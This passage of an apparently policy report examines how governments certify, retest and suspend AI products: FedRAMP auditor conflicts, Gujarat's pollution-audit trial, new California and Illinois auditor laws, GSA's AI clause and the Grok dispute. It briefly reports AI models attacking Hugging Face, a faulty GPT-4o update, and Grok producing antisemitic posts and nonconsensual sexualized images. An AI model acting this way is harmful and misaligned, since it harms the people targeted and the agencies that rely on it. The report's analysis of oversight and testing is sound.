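Kratos stands by its official assessment, which recommended the product. It "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve something it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every required diagram. It does not consider its discussions with FedRAMP backchannelling. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings. The only source for the claim about these two firms is therefore one unnamed person, although others who worked with FedRAMP confirmed that the private channel existed and had revealed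 security problems.

FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed back harder on Microsoft, and placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end with a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison, argued that if FedRAMP approves the auditors and then rejects their answers, it should take that up with the auditors. He has a point, because a certifier that doesn't trust an assessor's reports shouldn't let suppliers rely on them.

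A private warning is better than none, but an agency that reads only the official report never sees it. GSA told ProPublica that assessors should put such problems in a formal finding so that the provider can fix them. It also said that the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. That claim is hard to reconcile with the private channel, which FedRAMP set up because it thought assessors might hold back criticism of the companies paying them.

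Somebody also has to check the assessors, and FedRAMP has few people to do it. After the Trump administration's cuts, it had roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Its director has said the staff are "entirely focused on" delivering authorizations. The Marketplace had about 660 services in July 2026, or about 27 per employee, with a budget of about $15,000 per service. FedRAMP's first review of GCC High took 480 hours. If all 24 employees worked 1,800 hours a year and did only reviews of that length, they could finish 90 a year.

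GSA responds that FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But GAO found that some agencies could not show they had read the security reports they already receive. If neither FedRAMP nor the agency looks closely at a product, the only outsider who has examined it is the assessor its maker paid.

### The auditors of Gujarat

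The best evidence on whether payment changes what assessors report comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomized trial of 473 plants. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things together:

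- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. It was higher than the usual market price, which had often been too low to cover a proper audit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

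Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the trial's new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest about the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest firms.

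The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The emission limits stayed the same, but the plants became cleaner because the regulator was now likely to learn their true emissions.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment is the cheapest change to copy, but a list-keeper who copied only that, leaving fees low and results unchecked, could not expect the same improvement.

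### How much of this applies to AI

The entry test for a benefits assistant is similar to a pollution reading in that it produces a number, which the scheme compares with a limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement. In a back-check, another assessor could regrade the stored answers to see whether the first assessor was too generous, then put 500 new questions to the same version of the assistant.

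These back-checks must allow for chance. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, two unbiased tests of 500 questions will often differ by two percentage points, so one such gap doesn't prove bias. But if an assessor's scores averaged two points above the back-checks across nine products, the chance of a gap that large without bias would be less than one in 1,000.

Rechecking 20% of results is enough to deter habitual cheating. An assessor who inflates one score has a 20% chance of being rechecked on it, but one who inflates ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being rechecked on at least one of them. A cluster of scores just above the pass mark is weaker evidence of cheating than the cluster of pollution readings below the limit in Gujarat, because suppliers who know the pass mark may honestly aim for it.

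Other parts of the Gujarat trial would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure a chimney's emissions. Far fewer people can test whether an advanced model would attack a computer network, and many of them have worked for an AI company or would like to. If only two firms can do the work, choosing between them at random gives little protection. There is also no agreed measure of whether an agent is safe, so two careful assessors may disagree, and a bonus for agreement might encourage them to copy each other.

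AI developers also control access to their models, which can be expensive to test. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR did the work with a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack.

Accepting free credits doesn't prove bias, and without them the investigation might not have happened. But a group that can't afford its next investigation without more of them has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A list-keeper could require suppliers, as a condition of listing, to give free test access to whichever assessor it assigns. The credits would then be an ordinary cost of selling to the government, and the supplier could not withdraw them after a bad report.

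Gujarat's system is therefore a good model for routine tests of whether answers are correct, but a poor one for finding dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen before. Government laboratories are better placed to find such behaviour because they can use classified information about threats. But the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments suggests that even a laboratory that doesn't depend on AI companies for money depends on officials, who may not want it to publish findings about a product their own government is buying.

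### New laws for AI auditors

In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws about who may assess AI and when. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports the signing of California's two laws and describes the Illinois law. California's governor has also proposed a much stronger system, which is not law.

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Must developers undergo an assessment? |
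|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 9 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 9 | No, but it regulates the auditors |
| California's November report | Proposal | Yes, if the legislature adopts it |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law since July | Yes, every year from 2028, for the largest developers |

SB 813 creates a class of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept payment from the companies they assess at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. This stops a company from directly paying for a favorable report, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different organization the next year, and the fear of losing a client can influence an assessor.

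Developers don't have to use these organizations. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to one of the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Dropping this presumption made assessments less attractive to developers, but it also removed a strong reason to shop for a lenient assessor.

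AB 1405 is the more useful of the two for someone writing an assessor's contract. It prohibits auditors from assessing their own work or negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit firm also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law doesn't, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

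The law also requires each report to describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. A rule like this would have required Coalfire and Kratos to put any such difficulties with Microsoft in writing. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to pass it on to customers. An agency that wants to read about the gaps has to demand the full report in its contract.

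AB 1405 covers audits of the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. It may well not cover a test of whether a chatbot explains food benefits correctly. A list-keeper can still copy the bill's independence rules and ask whether an assessor is on the state's register, though under the law, registration is not an endorsement.

SB 813 gave California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set its criteria, and AB 1405 gave it until January 1, 2029 to open the register. California's Executive Order N-9-26 moved the first deadline up to May 1, 2027 and the second to December 1, 2027. Unregistered auditors must still stop offering these audits on January 1, 2029, a date the order doesn't change.

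The same order called for advice on requiring the largest developers to have verification organizations work inside their laboratories. Assessors there could watch a model during training instead of waiting for the finished product. But they would spend months beside the people they were judging, so any such scheme should rotate them.

The resulting report, which the Governor of California summarized on November 18, recommends compulsory independent testing. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would still have to settle who chooses the testers and who pays them, because "mandatory independent testing" could describe either Gujarat's old system or its new one.

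Illinois law already requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could save other governments some work, but they apply to the developer, so a small company that turns the developer's model into a benefits assistant would probably not need one.

### Whether outside assessment costs too much

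The usual objection to outside assessment is that it is too expensive and there are too few assessors. In July 2026 the US defence department, now called the Department of War, gave both reasons for suspending part of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The programme requires contractors to show that they can protect sensitive government information. In its first phase, which began in November 2025, contractors assess themselves. The second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have made assessment by an approved private firm a condition of winning many contracts.

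The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, on "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. She also said there were not enough assessors to do all the evaluations by November. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) adds that the certification programme was driving innovative companies out of the defence industry, which would delay equipment the armed forces needed.

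The law firm Pillsbury cites the department's estimate that about 76,000 businesses would need an outside assessment, at $104,670 to $117,768 each. At the lower price, the total is about $8 billion, or $2.7 billion a year over the three years a certificate lasts. A firm with $500,000 of defence work a year would spend about 7% of that revenue a year on its assessment. A proposal in Congress for $50 million in grants would have paid for fewer than 500 assessments.

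SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the cost of compliance for small businesses at over $7 billion. Some of that presumably pays for the security measures themselves. Contractors still have to protect government data during the pause, so suspending the assessments won't save them the whole amount.

The shortage of assessors is a good reason to start slowly, perhaps with the contractors that hold the most sensitive data, but it doesn't explain the whole decision. Byte Back (2026) reports that the department also told officials to remove from contracts the programme's highest level of assessment, which government staff carry out. The department says it will still run "select government-led assessments" against an existing security standard. Otherwise it will rely on contractors' own accounts, and NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) points out that enforcement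 now depends more on whether those accounts are accurate.

By September 9 the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came from contractors affected by the programme, many of whom would have had to pay for an assessment. Davies also said the programme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to contractors' self-assessments.

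Assessing the firms on an AI list is a much smaller job. Canada's list has 246 entries, so assessing every firm on it at the Pentagon's lower price would cost about $26 million. Testing products adds to the cost. The invented scheme described earlier, with 25 agencies and ten suppliers, needed 180 rounds of testing a year. At $30,000 a round, that is $5.4 million, and back-checking a fifth of the rounds would add about $1.1 million.

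If agencies spent $200 million a year through the list, a levy of 3.24% on sales would cover the total cost. A start-up with four new releases and $500,000 in sales would pay $16,200. If it had to hire its own assessor for each release, it would pay $120,000, almost a quarter of its revenue from the list. A supplier with $50 million in sales would pay about $1.6 million. It would no doubt object, but a bad assessment of its products would also do the most damage.

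With a levy on sales, a supplier that never sells anything gets tested for free. Most suppliers on G-Cloud sold nothing through it. The list-keeper could charge every applicant a deposit and return it after the first sale.

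## Deciding when to retest, suspend or remove a model

An assessor's report describes a product as it was during the test, so the operator of an approved list has to decide how long to rely on that report. Recertification is a new assessment that a product must pass to stay approved. An expiry date, a material change to the product, or an incident or alarm can trigger it. The operator needs all three, because each one misses faults that the others would catch.

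### What each trigger misses

An expiry date is the simplest trigger because nobody has to notice a problem first. It would have flagged supplier A in the invented list, whose only check was five years old. But AI companies release models much faster than certificates expire. Suppose an agency had certified GPT-5.6 for one year in August 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by November, when the certificate still had nine months to run. Staff might already be using these newer models, which would be uncertified if the certificate covered only GPT-5.6, or certified without being tested if it covered OpenAI's models in general.

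A developer can also retire a model before its certificate expires. The technology writer Zava (2026) reports in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that on September 30 Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. An agency that had given that version a one-year certificate in January would have lost it more than a month before the certificate expired.

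If a model is retested only when its certificate expires, a fault that begins the day after the test can continue until then. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day of the year, it will last six months on average before a one-year certificate expires. In the earlier example, the benefits assistant misled 200 more people a month when its serious error rate rose from 4% to 6%, so six months would mean 1,200 extra errors. Testing every three months would cut that to about 300, but the department would pay for four tests a year.

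Retesting after a material change focuses effort where the product is most likely to have got worse. But it depends on someone reporting the change and correctly judging that it matters, which OpenAI failed to do with the GPT-4o update. It also doesn't prompt a retest when the legislature raises an income limit but the assistant stays the same.

An incident or alarm can start a retest whatever the cause, but usually only after a fault has hurt someone. Many alarms are also false. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for certifying robots, argues that when serious faults are rare, most alarms will be false however one combines the warning signs. It recommends responding to weak alarms in ways that take few resources.

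For example, suppose a real fault occurs in one week out of 100, and the weekly check catches 80% of faults but raises a false alarm in 5% of the good weeks. The share of alarms that are real is then 0.8 × 0.01 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 14%. Because only about one alarm in seven is real, withdrawing the assistant at once would usually be a mistake, and the department should start by rerunning the questions that afternoon.

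### From asking permission to giving notice

FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) lets cloud providers choose looser change rules, under which they give notice of changes instead of asking permission. FedRAMP wants most providers on its traditional route to switch by the end of 2026. It says the old permission rule was one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services.

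Providers get more freedom to make changes but face firmer duties afterwards. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the new rules took effect on July 4, 2026, though FedRAMP will not enforce most of them on traditional certifications until January 1, 2027. A provider that neglects "Ongoing Certification" will lose its certificate. FedRAMP adopted this term to replace "continuous monitoring", which most people involved had come to think meant vulnerability scans. The duties still do not cover the quality of a chatbot's advice.

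GSA's standard AI clause, effective from October 19, 2026, covers advice. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's output more biased, less truthful or worse in quality, or that weakens the model's safeguards. According to Zava, the notice must explain the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that a contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

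The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, which may be long after the change. OpenAI identified the GPT-4o problem on April 27, 2025, and had restored the old version by about April 29. Under GSA's clause, it would have had until May 4 to tell agencies, so they might have heard about the problem only after it was fixed. The notice would still have been useful, because agencies could have checked the answers the faulty version gave.

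The clause provides for more warning when a supplier replaces a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. A contractor that resells someone else's model need only pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the new model when it becomes available. An agency using the retired Claude model through a reseller might not have heard about the retirement until October 7, which would have left 54 days to test a replacement.

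The government can also run its own automated assessments on the system that staff use. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June draft let the government run these without warning and without disclosing its benchmarks beforehand. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objecting that the final clause lets officials test for "unsolicited ideological content" without making clear what that means. Without a clear definition, a supplier can't know what to fix, and an official could use the vague wording to punish a company for its politics.

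Finally, the government can suspend use of a model at any time. Will reports that the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed its performance issues. The new wording lets an agency act before it has proved a fault, which is useful in an emergency. But it leaves the supplier unsure how to get the suspension lifted, so the agency should state the conditions for lifting it in the suspension order.

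### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a way to avoid both waiting for permission and hearing about changes too late. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a device maker describes future changes before making them. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining a scan-reading tool on images from a new type of scanner.
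- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any change that follows the plan without submitting a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally requires one.

The benefits department could use such a plan for the parts of the assistant that it controls. The plan could relax the certificate's strict rule on prompts by letting staff correct wording or update an income limit, as long as the assistant then matched its baseline results on the sentinel set and someone logged the edit. It would have to exclude new instructions, even ones that look harmless, like those xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025. The plan couldn't cover the underlying model, because the department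 doesn't know what the supplier will change next.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

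Treating a change of intended purpose as a reason to retest is a good idea, because a tool can become dangerous without any technical change. Suppose a department buys an assistant to explain food benefits and then uses it to rank claims for refusal. FedRAMP could treat the service as unchanged, but the ranking would be a new purpose under the EU Act. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk under the Act, while an assistant that only explains the rules may well not be.

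Providers of high-risk systems must also run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing evidence about performance throughout the system's life. They generally must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner for the most serious kinds. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027, so buyers should confirm the date before relying on them in a contract.

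The Act's main weakness as a template for an approved list is that providers usually assess their own benefits systems. A new assessment after a substantial modification could therefore be the provider checking its own work again. A list-keeper who adopted the same trigger for reassessment would also need to assign an independent assessor.

### Proposals for certificates that expire or can be revoked

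Several recent papers propose certificates that change as the product changes. None of the three proposals described here has been tested on an approved list in use.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for one system in one use and jurisdiction. The certificate would have an expiry date and a public status, which hospitals or insurers could check automatically. The status could change to suspended or revoked. This would be useful for a government list, because every agency would see a suspension at the same time.

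Saparning's decision rule needs more work. A system gets five scores, including one for Risk, and must reach a threshold on each. But Saparning defines Risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, so unless a high score means low risk, the rule would reject safe systems and approve dangerous ones.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) suggests letting a certificate lapse in part. Each piece of evidence would have its own expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If a benefits department revised the calculator its AI assistant uses, for example, only the results of tests that used the calculator would lapse, and the assistant's results on explaining how to apply would stay valid.

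This could save a lot of testing, but only if the department knows which parts affect which answers. A system prompt affects every answer, so a new instruction could invalidate nearly everything. Changes can also combine unexpectedly, as OpenAI thought they had with GPT-4o. A short retest should therefore include some questions on parts that should not have changed. Srivastava says no one has validated the method, and demonstrates it on an invented refund system.

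If a system gets worse, Eide and Holt would reduce what it may do. If instead the conditions it works in no longer match the test conditions, they would recertify it for the new conditions or revise what the certificate covers. For example, if a benefits assistant suddenly receives thousands of questions about severance pay, its old test may no longer represent its work, even though the assistant hasn't become faulty.

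They also want confirmed failures to be included as compulsory cases in the next test, and a single odd reading to affect the certificate only after it is confirmed. The second rule needs an exception for serious harm. Eide and Holt make one for robots, where a collision, for example, triggers an immediate safety response.

### What retesting costs

Contractors and officials have raised three main objections to stricter rules on model changes. Tiered retesting, which matches the size of the test to the change and the model's use, partly answers each of them, as does sharing test results between agencies.

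The first objection to permission rules is that they delay security fixes. FedRAMP had good reason to call its old procedure a bottleneck, and a rule that every change must wait is hard to defend. A tiered scheme can let the supplier install an urgent fix first, as FedRAMP's emergency rule does. This is harder with AI because the fix may come in a new model that also answers questions differently. The benefits department might have to accept the new model, limit it to the most common questions and finish a short test within days. If another agency has already tested the same version, the wait will be shorter. Some risk remains either way, but leaving a known security hole in the assistant could expose claimants' data.

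The second objection is that repeated tests favour large suppliers. The start-up in the earlier example would spend $120,000 a year, almost a quarter of its sales, on four full tests. The total would be lower if one release got the full 500 questions and the other three got 150 each. If cost is proportional to the number of questions, each short test would cost $9,000 and the year's total would be $57,000, about 11% of sales.

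Shorter tests are less accurate. The assistant that is right 88% of the time has a 9.3% chance of passing a 500-question test, but about a 27% chance of passing one with 150 questions. Its chance of passing three short tests in a row is about 2%. Short tests are therefore acceptable between full tests, but they are a poor replacement for them.

Sharing helps most when many small companies build on the same model. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* warned that small firms using a platform with frequent updates might struggle to keep up with the notices required by an early draft of GSA's clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of contractors, told GSA that its members can be responsible only for what they control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports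 that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for how another company's model behaves.

These companies want fewer duties, but they are right that a reseller can't test or explain a change it never saw. The developer should send one notice to the list-keeper, who can test the new model once for everybody. Suppose ten companies split the $57,000 cost of testing the underlying model, and each spends another $36,000 on four short tests of its own prompts and documents. Each pays about $42,000 in total, or 8% of a start-up's $500,000 in sales. FedScoop reports that GSA wants to handle testing for agencies through USAi, which could provide the shared part. A mistake in a shared test would affect every agency, so a second team should repeat some of the tests.

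The third objection is that vague triggers can bring buyers too many notices from cautious suppliers and too few from confident ones. GSA's clause applies to a "material change that materially increases" bias, which leaves a lot to the supplier's judgement. A supplier might report a slight drop in quality, like the one Anthropic accepted in Claude Code, or might decide it was immaterial and say nothing.

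If ten suppliers each report one change a week to 25 agencies, the agencies together receive 13,000 notices a year. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 2,170 hours, more than a full-time job. If suppliers send each notice only to the list-keeper, it reads 520 a year, which takes about 87 hours.

The scheme can also list changes that suppliers must always report, such as a new model, hidden instruction, filter or reasoning setting, so that nobody has to decide whether those changes are "material". The list-keeper can then run a short test and warn agencies if the results change. Agencies with high-risk systems should still receive every notice about the versions they use, because the general test might miss a problem in a specific use, such as benefits advice.

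### A schedule for two uses

The invented schedule below covers two products with very different risks. One helps staff draft memos, which they read before sending. The other is the assistant that tells the public who is eligible for food and housing benefits.

| | Internal drafting | Benefits eligibility advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate expires | After two years | After one year, or when the supplier withdraws the model version |
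| Changes that require a retest | A new model, or new access to files, email or the web | Any change to the model, route, prompt, tools, filters, sources, language or use, except edits under an approved plan |
| Alarms that require a retest | A confirmed data leak, or twice the usual rate of complaints | A confirmed drop on the sentinel set, an alarm from the monthly checks of real answers, or an error that could affect many claimants |
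| Size of test | 100 drafting tasks, which the central team runs once for all agencies | 500 new questions for renewal or a new model; 150 for a smaller change |
| Deadline | 30 days after a change, while staff keep using the tool | Before the change goes live, or five working days after an emergency fix |
| Who decides | The list-keeper's head of testing | The department's benefits director, on an independent assessor's report |

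A test of 100 drafting tasks is small, but it would catch a common fault. If the new model invents a fact in one memo out of 20, the test has only a 0.6% chance of missing the fault. At one memo out of 200, that chance rises to about 61%. The agency can accept that risk for a drafting tool, since staff are supposed to check the facts. The risk would be too high for public advice, because most claimants can't tell when an answer is wrong.

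Grading 500 benefits answers at ten minutes each takes 83 hours, so two caseworkers could finish in a little over a week. That fits within the 15 days GSA's clause allows for a minor version, if the contractor provides access. Writing 500 questions at an hour each would take two people more than six weeks, so the department needs a bank of unused questions before any notice arrives.

About 100 questions in the 150-question test should cover whatever changed, and the other 50 should be spread across the rest of the assistant's work. If the department adds a collection of housing guidance, for example, those 50 questions might show that the assistant has started quoting it in answers about food benefits.

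The benefits director has a reason to keep the assistant running, because caseworkers would otherwise have to answer the questions it handles. The officer who monitors the assistant should therefore be able to restrict it for ten working days without the director's consent. Restoring it should require both a passing test and the director's signature. If the officer and the director disagree, the list-keeper can decide.

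### Suspending a product in steps

Suspension is easier to use if it doesn't have to mean switching everything off. Suppose the sentinel set shows a sharp drop in the assistant's Spanish answers, and a second run that afternoon confirms it. The serious error rate in Spanish has risen from 4% to 30%. With 1,000 Spanish answers a month, the fault would mislead 260 more people a month, or almost nine a day. The department could respond like this:

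1. Restrict, within one working day. The monitoring officer turns off Spanish answers and leaves English running. The list-keeper warns other agencies that use the same model and stops new orders for Spanish-language services.
2. Switch to a fallback on the same day. Spanish-speaking claimants get a phone number, or the backup assistant if it has passed a Spanish test. At ten minutes a call, 1,000 questions a month would keep one caseworker busy. If the department had shut down the whole assistant, it would have needed about ten.
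3. Investigate, within ten working days. The department saves the logs, asks the supplier what changed and runs the same questions on the previous version if it is still available. It also identifies claimants who may have received wrong answers and writes to them.
4. Retest after the repair. The assistant has to pass a new 150-question test, with 100 of the questions in Spanish, and get every confirmed failure right. The old failures alone are not enough, because the supplier could fix those answers and leave similar ones wrong.
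5. Restore or remove, within 30 days of the alarm. If the repair works, the department turns Spanish back on and checks more real answers than usual for a month. If the assistant fails twice, the Spanish approval ends.

Removing the whole product is reasonable if the supplier hides a change, refuses access to investigators, or can't fix a fault that restrictions don't contain. Before permanent removal, the list-keeper should give the supplier the evidence and a few days to answer, but it should restrict the product first if people are at risk. FedRAMP's emergency inbox test shows the value of announcing penalties and deadlines in advance. Will reports that the 25% cap in GSA's clause applies to the affected order after a termination for cause, so the supplier may still owe little of the cost of leaving its product.

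A written reason also protects the list-keeper, because a removal based on published test results would be easier to defend in court than the exclusion of Anthropic. Agencies need to know which parts of government a decision covers. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested Anthropic and President Trump were "in tune", but the Pentagon's Emil Michael later said the company was still a designated supply chain risk. A public status page should state who imposed a restriction, which products and agencies it covers, and when the next decision is due.

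The fallback has to be ready even if the product is working well. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered a leading AI developer to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, apparently for reasons of national security. An agency's foreign contractors could have lost access overnight, although no test had found anything wrong with the models' answers. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, advises organizations to plan for models becoming unavailable.

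### The dispute over Grok

The dispute over federal agencies' use of Grok is a good test case for these steps, because the public evidence was serious but mostly concerned versions the agencies might not have been using.

GSA's dealings with xAI were already controversial before the images that led to the call for suspension. In 2025 *Wired* reported that an earlier federal deal for Grok had fallen through, and two of its sources believed the chatbot's antisemitic posts were the reason. GSA replied that its approach was a "careful balance of speed and rigor", according to FedScoop. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* reports Grok's approval that September. Some Democrats in Congress and dozens of left-leaning advocacy groups had objected that Grok was inaccurate, biased and prone to hate speech.

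Around the start of 2026, Grok generated sexualized images of women and children without their consent. Regulators in several countries began inquiries, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigned against the deployment, argued that federal agencies should stop using Grok until a full safety review was complete.

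Branch mainly argues that, under existing federal guidance, agencies are supposed to reassess an AI system when new evidence appears and stop using it if they can't adequately reduce the risk. The danger was foreseeable, because more than 30 organizations had warned the White House months earlier. Suspending Grok would keep agencies from becoming more dependent on it while the questions remained open, and would not be a finding of guilt. The Pentagon was instead planning to bring leading AI models, including Grok, onto "every unclassified and classified network".

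Branch also answers three objections. The first is that suspension would harm American innovation, and he replies that pausing one product doesn't stop the government from using others. The second is that suspension would be political censorship, which he rejects because agencies routinely drop vendors that fail safety or performance requirements. The third is that every language model has flaws, and he answers that other models' flaws don't excuse Grok's.

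That last reply is right if the scheme has a fixed minimum standard, since a product that falls below it should fail however its rivals perform. But the government still needs to run the same test on the rivals, because replacing Grok with one that also fails would not make agencies safer. Publishing the comparison would also be a better answer to the charge of political bias than saying that procurement is neutral.

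Josh Gruenbaum, who led GSA's purchasing arm, said that the agency "rigorously" evaluates frontier models, including xAI's, and had followed established procedures, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI. According to the same report, Grok was not among the models available on USAi. An agency could therefore buy Grok through a GSA agreement but not try it on GSA's own testing platform.

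Branch makes a good case for a temporary restriction, but his evidence is weaker for stopping every federal use of Grok at once. The sexualized images came from public versions, which differ from the one xAI sells to businesses. xAI said it had added safeguards, yet Branch cites independent tests in which the standalone Grok website and app still produced such images. Because results can differ depending on how people access Grok, there is reason to test the government version directly.

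The steps used for the benefits assistant would have worked here too. GSA could have stopped new orders and turned off image generation wherever the federal product offered it. Agencies that used Grok for ordinary office work had other approved chatbots they could use instead. A team that did not depend on the sale could then have tested whether the government version refused harmful requests. The team would have needed legal advice, because making sexual images of children is a crime even in a test. GSA could have restored that version for specific uses if it passed, or removed it if xAI refused access or couldn't fix the fault.

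GSA says it followed its procedures, but this is hard for outsiders to judge because it has not published a pass mark for its tests or a rule for when new evidence should lead to a suspension.
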